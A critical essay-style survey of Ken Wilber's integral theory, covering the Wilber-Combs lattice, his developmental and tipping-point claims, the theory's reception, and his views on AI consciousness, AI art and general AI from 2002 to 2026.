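Steve McIntosh, an integral philosopher who admires much of Wilber's work, argued in 2007 that Wilber fails to separate his philosophy from his own Hindu and Buddhist religion. Wouter Hanegraaff, a historian of esotericism, had made a related criticism in 2002. He found Wilber highly intelligent and well read, but thought his theory incompatible with critical scholarship because Wilber believed that only someone with a religious point of view could understand religion. Wilber answers with his broad definition of science, in which contemplatives rely on a repeatable practice rather than a creed, but this cannot establish an infinite ground either.

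### The Wilber-Combs lattice

*Integral Spirituality* also corrected a flaw in Wilber's older scheme. *The Atman Project* had put the mystical levels above the ordinary ones, which implied that people had to master reason before reaching the mystical levels. But many of the great mystics lived in societies that Wilber places at the mythic stage, where people take their group's sacred stories as literal truth.

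Wilber and the psychologist Allan Combs separately arrived at much the same solution, which they named the Wilber-Combs lattice. It is a grid with stages up the side, from archaic through mythic, rational and pluralistic to integral, and states across the top. The states are ordinary waking, the "subtle" state of visions and inner light, the formless "causal" state, and the nondual state, in which the division between observer and observed disappears. A person at any stage can enter any state, but will interpret it with the ideas available at that stage.

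Two Christians on the same retreat might each see a brilliant inner light and feel that it loves them. In Wilber's terms, both are in a subtle state but at different stages, and the experience makes each of them surer of what they already believed. The one at the mythic stage is certain that the light is Christ, takes it as proof that only her church can save people, and goes home determined to convert the neighbors. The one at the pluralistic stage may also call the light Christ, but he assumes that a Hindu would be equally right to call it Krishna, and he goes home and joins an interfaith group.

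If this is right, meditation alone will not make people more tolerant, and a teacher can be an expert in altered states and still be a bigot. For example, Brian Victoria showed in *Zen at War* (1997) that respected Japanese Zen masters had supported their country's militarism. The lattice explains such cases better than a single ladder could. It also brings Wilber closer to Grof, whose patients had reported mystical experiences without first passing through the ladder's lower stages.

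It is harder to establish that the two people on the retreat were in the *same* state. Wilber has only their reports, and both have already interpreted what they saw. Scholars who reject the idea of a common mystical core would say that the two never had the same experience. The example also doesn't show that their stages caused their interpretations to differ, since their churches may have taught them different things. A researcher could test this by measuring people's stages before a retreat and checking whether the scores predicted their interpretations better than their religious upbringing did.

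### Five kinds of wholeness

Wilber published much less in the decade after 2008 because of poor health, but he returned to long books with *The Religion of Tomorrow* (2017). In it, he argues that each of the great religions should keep its contemplative training and add what its founders could not have known, including the stages of psychological development and modern psychotherapy. Buddhism is his main example. He also describes two ways a move to a new stage can go wrong. People may fail to let go of the old stage, which he calls an addiction, or fail to keep what was good in it, which he calls an allergy. For example, someone who leaves a fundamentalist church might keep craving certainty or come to despise everything religious.

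*Finding Radical Wholeness* (2024) turns the theory into a program for the individual, with five tasks:

- *Waking up* means experiencing unity with everything, whether through meditation or spontaneously.
- *Growing up* means moving through the stages of development.
- *Opening up* means developing one's various intelligences, such as the emotional and the moral.
- *Cleaning up* means taking back parts of the mind that one has disowned.
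- *Showing up* means paying attention to all four quadrants.

Wilber told Torrent how the therapist Fritz Perls approached the fourth task. Perls would ask an anxious client to imagine the anxiety in an empty chair and ask it, "Why are you doing this to me?" The client then moved to that chair and answered as the anxiety, perhaps with "Because you always mess things up." As the client argued both sides, they began to recognize the accusing voice as their own. Wilber said the anxiety was visibly falling within ten or fifteen minutes.

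The tasks add little new theory, since they correspond to the states, levels, lines, shadow and quadrants of his earlier books. But separating them is useful because it makes clear that years of meditation may do nothing for a bad temper, and the tasks are easier to remember than AQAL.

In February 2026 Wilber said he was writing a book about some fourteen kinds of truth, including mathematical, ethical, mythological and literary truth. He got the idea from listening to the psychologist Jordan Peterson debate the journalist Douglas Murray. He thought they could never agree because Peterson was defending the truth of myths and Murray the truth of facts. He also had in mind a book simple enough for a ten-year-old, because a critic had called him too intellectual.

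The idea works well for novels, since *Crime and Punishment* can teach a reader about guilt even though Raskolnikov never existed. The idea works less well for religion, where people often disagree about the same kind of truth. If one person says that Jesus physically rose from the dead and another says he did not, one of them is wrong about a fact. Calling the first claim mythological truth would misrepresent what most believers mean.

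### Forty cultures and ten percent

In the same interview, Wilber defended developmental psychology as real science. His main example was Jane Loevinger's stages, which he said researchers had tested in over 40 cultures "with zero exceptions".

Loevinger, who worked at Washington University in St. Louis, asked people to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "Raising a family". Trained raters then compared the answers with examples in a manual and assigned each person to a stage. John Manners and Kevin Durkin reviewed the research in 2001 and found substantial support for both the theory and the test.

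"Zero exceptions" is a much stronger claim, and Wilber cited no study for it. Researchers have to follow the same people for years to show that individuals pass through the stages in order, and most studies of this kind test each person only once. The manual also places every answer on Loevinger's scale, so people in a culture where they matured along some other path would still get scores on it. Very few people score at the highest stages, where Wilber most needs the evidence.

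He then went further and said that all of the hundred or so models in the back of his *Integral Psychology* (2000) had been tested in more than 40 cultures. This can't be right, because the charts include the schemes of Plotinus, a third-century philosopher, and the Indian mystic Sri Aurobindo, neither of whom devised a psychological test.

Wilber also claims that a culture changes once 10 percent of its people reach a new stage. As evidence, he told Volckmann in 2010 that the American and French revolutions, and then the end of slavery, came after a tenth of the population became rational. He said the upheavals of the 1960s followed when a tenth became pluralistic. He put the share of people at the integral stage at 4 to 5 percent and said that many developmentalists thought it might reach 10 percent "within a decade or so".

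Nobody gave developmental tests to the population in 1776, so the first of these percentages is a guess. The claim also oversimplifies the history, since the United States kept slavery for almost ninety years after declaring independence. Two studies of tipping points concern minorities that push for one particular opinion or convention. In a computer model by Jierui Xie and colleagues (2011), a minority that never changed its mind could win over everyone else once it passed about 10 percent. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which groups had to agree on a name for a picture, and found that the minority needed to be about 25 percent. People who share a stage of development can disagree about almost everything, so we can't use either figure to predict what would happen if 10 percent of a country became integral.

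In 2026 Wilber still hoped for the 10 percent, but he expected less from it. In 2010 he had predicted a transformation as profound as if everyone had adopted integral values. He now told Torrent that people throughout the culture would at least have heard of the integral level and vaguely understand it.

### Reception

Integral theory has been most successful with coaches and consultants. Jakonen, who is a coach himself, argues that we should judge Wilber's ideas partly by how people use them. Wilber's examples of their use include a group of four medical clinics around Denver and the work of Martín Burt, who runs an anti-poverty organization in Paraguay. Wilber is not always careful with the details. He told Volckmann that Burt had been president of Paraguay, but Burt had been mayor of its capital, Asunción.

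Universities have shown less interest. Wilber says most of the significant universities he knows of have at least one integral theorist, but he gives no list. Some supporters thought the movement depended too heavily on him. *Formation of the Institute for Integral Studies (IFIS)* (2009), a blog post, welcomed a new research group because integral work was "doomed to remain insular" as long as it was largely a Ken Wilber movement. The end of the journal six years later suggests this worry was reasonable.

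People who knew something about Wilber often objected to his manner or his business. Salon noted in 2008 that some critics found him arrogant, partly because he seemed to hint that he was highly enlightened. In *Wilber's post-metaphysical turn*, Ivakhiv (2011) reported that others saw the Institute and its offshoots as cultish "commercial hucksters". Ivakhiv was more forgiving about the selling, pointing out that people without university jobs have to make a living. He thought other philosophers could learn from Wilber how to make ideas relevant to people's lives.

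Wilber's business has an unusual conflict of interest. It both defines the higher stages and sells courses for reaching them, so it has a reason to keep its customers believing in the ranking, though selling courses is itself no worse than charging tuition. Wilber told Volckmann that most members of his organizations were probably still at first-tier stages, but that he still wanted to offer "a turquoise product for turquoise people by turquoise people". Turquoise is one of the two second-tier colors.

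The theory still has skeptics. In March 2026 Christopher Kavanagh and Matthew Browne discussed Wilber for more than two and a half hours on their podcast, *Decoding the Gurus*. They joked that the theory absorbs every religion and philosophy, and that resisting it probably counts as "first-tier thinking".

In 2006 Wilber attacked his online critics in a long, abusive post in which he compared himself to the gunfighter Wyatt Earp. Four years later he told Volckmann that he supported self-criticism in the integral community and had revised his model five times. He added that he found none of the major criticisms valid, except for those he had already incorporated. His revisions are to his credit, and some, such as the lattice, improved the theory. But critics have little reason to offer new objections if he says the model already includes every valid one.

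## Wilber on artificial intelligence, 2002 to 2026

Wilber's comments on artificial intelligence come from a satirical novel and a handful of interviews, and in most of the interviews he discussed it for only a few minutes. He has never written a nonfiction book about it.

### The student in *Boomeritis*

The hero of *Boomeritis* (2002), Wilber's first published novel, is also called Ken Wilber and studies AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to a Library Journal review that Bookmate reprints, the student believes that within 30 years people will be able to upload their consciousness to computers, moving from carbon-based to silicon-based life. *AI, Consciousness, and the Collapse of the Four Quadrants*, an essay Visser produced with ChatGPT, describes the novel's idea as a race between carbon and silicon to become truly conscious first.

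The student then comes across a series of lectures at an "Integral Center", a stand-in for Wilber's own institute. There he learns about the stages of development and about "boomeritis", Wilber's name for the mixture of egalitarian ideals and narcissism he saw in his own generation. Library Journal found the book highly entertaining. Kirkus Reviews called it "talky and tedious", and Publishers Weekly saw little in it beyond a thinly disguised theory of consciousness. Wilber said he made it flat deliberately, to parody postmodern writing.

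The plot suggests that the student's opinions are not the author's, although the two share a name. The student arrives believing in uploading, and the lectures lead him to a wider idea of evolution. Two years before the novel, in *A Theory of Everything*, Wilber had listed AI among the new dangers. Uploading also assumes that a mind is a pattern that could run on any material, and Wilber's later arguments imply that this is false. The novel is good evidence that he was interested in conscious machines early on, but not that he expected them by the 2030s.

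### Skimming off the cream

Some years later Integral Life released a talk by Wilber called "The Future of Artificial Intelligence". In his introductory essay on Integral Life, deVos mentions Siri, Cortana and Google Now, and recent warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk about military AI, which suggests a date of about 2015.

deVos compares the human mind to a glass onion, with a layer for each step of evolution from atoms to the human brain. Engineers, he says, are trying to reproduce the outermost layers using only the materials of the innermost. He also worries that an AI built this way would share no evolutionary heritage with us, and so would have nothing in common with us. That seems less likely now than it did in 2015. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they take in a good deal of human culture even though they have none of our biology.

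Schluter and Jean's *The Evolution of Consciousness*, an interview for *Conscious Community Magazine*, has the argument in Wilber's own words. It probably dates from 2017 or early 2018. The introduction announces *The Religion of Tomorrow* for May 2018, although the book came out in 2017, and the podcast's theme music has a 2017 copyright.

Wilber begins with two kinds of consciousness that he says appear in nearly all metaphysical systems. "Relative" consciousness is the everyday kind, which people use to reason and talk. "Ultimate" consciousness is the experience of unity known in Zen as satori. As far as he knows, nobody in AI is working on the ultimate kind, and no algorithm comes close to it.

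He thinks AI has done fairly well with some parts of relative consciousness, such as translation and chess, but that computers still cannot do many things that a cat, a deer or a child in its first year can do. His main example is recognizing patterns across several senses, as a baby does when it matches a voice to a face.

Wilber explains this gap by the history of awareness. In his account, an atom has prehension, a minimal spark of awareness. When atoms form a molecule, the molecule has its own prehension and the atoms keep theirs. The same happens as molecules form cells, and so on up through fish, reptiles and mammals. The first human body therefore contained every earlier kind of awareness, and all of them are still present in every rational thought. AI researchers, he says, "skim that thin top cream off" and try to simulate it. If consciousness has this history and they continue this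 way, they will never reach general intelligence, let alone satori. He gave the field a "mixed report card".

The observation behind Wilber's argument is a good one, but the roboticist Hans Moravec made it in 1988 and offered a simpler explanation. Moravec pointed out that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like toddlers. He suggested that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and comparatively crude. On his account, engineers lack much of the complicated know-how that evolution built up. Wilber's argument requires that prehension is missing as well, but he gives no reason to think it is.

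Wilber's picture of the brain is also out of date. He describes a reptilian brainstem, to which evolution added an old mammalian limbic system and then a primate neocortex. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen explain in their 2020 article *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that vertebrates share the same basic brain regions. Evolution modified these regions in different ways and did not simply add new layers on top of old ones.

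### How the forecast has held up

In the same interview, Wilber defined general AI as intelligence that can recognize patterns across different senses or domains, an ability researchers can test for.

Engineers have since built systems that do much of it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in text, sound and images through a single network. A user can send it a photo of a broken bicycle and ask aloud how to fix it.

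This came more than 25 years after a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match, so Wilber was right that it was the harder problem. But he had said that the whole approach was heading in the wrong direction, and engineers managed it without adding anything like a limbic system. If the missing awareness of cells and reptiles were the obstacle, it is hard to see how such a system could work at all. (Matching sights to sounds isn't everything he had in mind. A cat can also land on a narrow fence.)

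Wilber said that AI would not reach a general intelligence that was "actually representing what relative consciousness is", so he could reply that these systems connect pictures, sounds and words without being conscious of anything. That may well be true, but if a system's performance is not evidence of whether it is conscious, then the failures he cited in 2017 did not support his view either.

### Peacocks and paintbrushes

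After an AI-generated picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, deVos and Wilber devoted an episode of *The Ken Show* to AI art, which Integral Life (2022) published with a transcript. Wilber roughly defined art as beauty plus a perspective or intention. He said a peacock's tail is only beautiful, but the bird makes art when it sings and dances to express something. In his view, an algorithm has no intent, consciousness or meaning, so it can produce a beautiful object, but only a person's intention can make that object art.

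deVos tried to work out whose intention that was. He found one agent at the keyboard and others among the designers of the software, and concluded that the program was something like a paintbrush. Wilber agreed.

deVos's own example makes the comparison doubtful. He had asked the program Midjourney for a silhouette in a psychedelic tunnel, to illustrate a talk about how nothing in life is permanent. The picture came back with a row of small rugs under the figure's feet. He had not asked for rugs, but he saw at once that they suited his theme of temporary ground. A paintbrush does not add rugs. He was more like a photographer who comes across a good scene and recognizes it, which still fits Wilber's formula, since the photographer supplies the perspective. His list of agents also leaves out the artists whose pictures the program learned from, and they certainly had intentions.

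Wilber then gave his clearest reason for denying awareness to AI. Living holons "all have intent, they all have a prehension", he said, and algorithms lack this crucial quality. But an algorithm is a set of instructions, and nobody supposes that instructions on paper are aware. The harder question is whether the physical machine that carries them out is aware, because in Wilber's theory every atom in that machine has an inside.

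### "Single" and "general" AI

On February 14, 2026, Torrent asked Wilber how he saw the human role changing as AI began to imitate intelligence and creativity. He answered that intelligence and consciousness are different, since a conscious being can be clever or stupid. He divided AI into two types. He said "single AI", such as ChatGPT, works in one area and impresses people because it calculates so fast, but has no sense of an inner self. "General AI", he said, will be aware of its own thoughts and will do something we could properly call thinking. He expects it to arrive, to "blow the field wide open" and to frighten many people.

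"Single" is a poor description of ChatGPT, because people use the same program to write software, translate letters and plan meals. Torrent, a psychotherapist with more than 40 years' experience, told Wilber that its answers to her deepest questions about consciousness had sometimes moved her to tears.

Wilber's definition of general AI is more of a problem. Most researchers use the term for a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, whether or not it is conscious. Wilber includes self-awareness in the definition, which recombines intelligence and consciousness just after he separated them. He has no name for a machine that could do everything a scientist does but had no inner life, though his own distinction implies that such a machine is possible. He did say that intelligence and consciousness should come together where they are "supposed to", so perhaps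 he meant that a complete mind needs both. That would be a claim about what a good mind is like, and it gives no reason to expect engineers to produce one.

Wilber's definition of general AI had also changed since the *Conscious Community* interview. General AI has largely arrived by his earlier test, which was recognizing patterns across senses and domains, but not by his 2026 test. Nobody knows how to check for the latter, because a program can describe its own reasoning without feeling anything. Wilber also didn't explain why he now expected something he had once said would never come from skimming off the top layer, even though a model trained largely on text seems an extreme case of skimming.

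Wilber also ties the danger of AI to self-awareness, a mistake that could matter in practice. A program that can find weaknesses in a bank's computers can do harm whether or not it has an inner self, so people who wait for signs of self-awareness before they worry could miss the danger.

### Can a computer have an inside?

In Wilber's scheme a computer is an artefact, so it has no awareness of its own. The silicon atoms in a chip have prehension, as the atoms in a rock do, but they do not combine to make the machine aware. If so, silicon could never have won the race in *Boomeritis*.

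Wilber also needs this rule because of his test for ranking two holons, which is that the higher one could not exist without the lower. Computers could not exist without people, but people lived without computers for a very long time. If computers counted as holons, the test would rank them above people.

The rule conflicts with what he told Torrent. A self-aware computer would be an artefact with an inside, and the theory, at least as Kofman sets it out, does not allow for one. Wilber could say that a machine might become a holon, but he would have to explain how this happens and how anyone could tell.

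Kofman's second criterion, that an artefact gets its organization from its maker, is hard to apply to a language model. It works for a robotic assembly line, which engineers plan in detail. The engineers behind a language model choose its general design and how it learns, but not the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Those numbers come from training on text by millions of people. It is therefore unclear who organized the model, much as with the engineered bacteria that Kofman set aside, though this doesn't make the model conscious.

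Alan Kazlev, an early enthusiast for the integral movement who later lost patience with it, takes the opposite view from Wilber. In *Liberating Digital Minds*, a manifesto he wrote with the help of several chatbots, he argues that AI is already sentient, based on panpsychism, the view that mind exists throughout nature. Panpsychism alone can't establish that, because even if every grain of sand had some awareness, a dune might have none of its own. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Wilber is right that a pile of aware things is not automatically an aware thing, but he has no independent way of telling which collections are more than piles. His theory therefore permits a conscious machine only if he changes the definition of an artefact, and it gives him no way to recognize one.

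### Integral Design and the AI companies

Wilber told Torrent that Integral Institute had formed a branch to work out how AI could connect with integral theory and to prepare for self-aware AI. "I think we're calling it: Integral Design," he said. The branch does not appear to have published anything under that name.

The nearest thing to a product is *Integral Thinking Meets AI*, a set of experimental tools that his media company, Integral Life, began building after advanced language models appeared in 2022. One tool is meant to find what each side of a polarized argument gets right and what it misses. Another analyzes artworks using Wilber's theory of art, and a third describes how any object or idea would look from different positions in AQAL.

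Wilber says integral theory comes from the turquoise stage, where he puts only about 0.5 percent of people. Yet a language model can apply the theory on request without having developed through any stages. If its answers are as good as those of a person at the turquoise stage, then giving good integral answers is not evidence of having reached that stage. A chatbot could presumably also do well on Loevinger's sentence test.

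The same difficulty affects an idea Wilber had in 2018. In Voices of VR's *Ken Wilber on Transformational VR*, he told the podcaster Kent Bye that a video game could help people develop by giving more points for responses from higher stages. Some players might grow, but others would just learn which responses earned the most points.

Wilber has also said he is working directly with AI companies, according to the notes for the March 2026 episode of *Decoding the Gurus*. The episode's Audible listing gives an interview by Suma Gowda as the hosts' source. According to the notes, listeners will learn how he is helping these companies build integral thinking into their algorithms, and the implications for human evolution "are hard to fathom". The remark is a joke and not an argument, but some skepticism is reasonable. The notes name no company, and without an example of something a company changed,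 readers can't tell a serious collaboration from a few friendly conversations.

### A conversation with Cassian

In May 2026, Wilber apparently talked for about 45 minutes with Cassian, an AI from a project called Consciera. The evidence for what he said is weak. Two chatbots, Grok and ChatGPT, wrote the account in Visser's *Ken Wilber's Conversation with AI*, and ChatGPT's part describes Wilber's "likely response" instead of reporting what he said.

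By this account, Wilber had earlier said that AI lacks real creativity because it cannot hold a paradox without resolving it. That is plausible, since he also stressed AI's need for creativity in Inspired Evolution's interview *World's Smartest Man EXPOSES Mind-Blowing Truths* (2024), according to a summary. Cassian described holding such a paradox, then applied the pre/trans fallacy to its own case. It asked how Wilber would distinguish a system that never had rational boundaries and merely imitates integration from one that has gone beyond such boundaries. Wilber reportedly replied that careful observation would reveal the differences, and asked for specific examples. He also said that there were more than 100 models of development and that "nobody has heard of your pathway before".

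Cassian asked a good question, and "careful observation" barely answers it, since both systems would produce the same words. If Wilber did make the comment about a new pathway, it is his most open comment on AI. It also conflicts with the argument about the missing layers, because it allows that a machine might get near the top of his sequence without passing through the earlier stages.

### Safety and regulation

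Wilber seems to have made no proposals on AI safety or regulation. The closest he has come is his comment in 2000 that some legal limits on dangerous technologies would be necessary but would fail without a growth in wisdom.

Torrent hoped Wilber would write an "integral manifesto" setting out the limits and ethics of AI, and asked why consciousness should have to be carbon-based. Wilber replied that people would have to start talking about information as well as mass and energy. He described a line of cars at a traffic light. When the light turns green, the cars move forward one after another, while the gap between them travels back down the line. He treated the gap as information moving in the opposite direction from the mass and energy, and complained that Einstein's E = mc² has no symbol for information.

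He is right about the traffic, but physicists have already connected information with energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. More importantly, a company or a government can't use any of this to decide what an AI should be allowed to do.

His colleagues have got further. For *Why Everyone Is Right (And Wrong) About AI*, Lepp made a short film in which one performer plays nine characters with different views of AI, then discussed it with deVos. They argue that companies answerable for quarterly earnings cannot reliably balance innovation against safety, however good their intentions. They also ask which version of humanity an AI should be aligned with, since people are badly at odds with their own values. The point about earnings is more useful because it implies that someone outside the companies has to change the incentives, for example through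 liability or compulsory testing. Wilber has yet to say what he would support.
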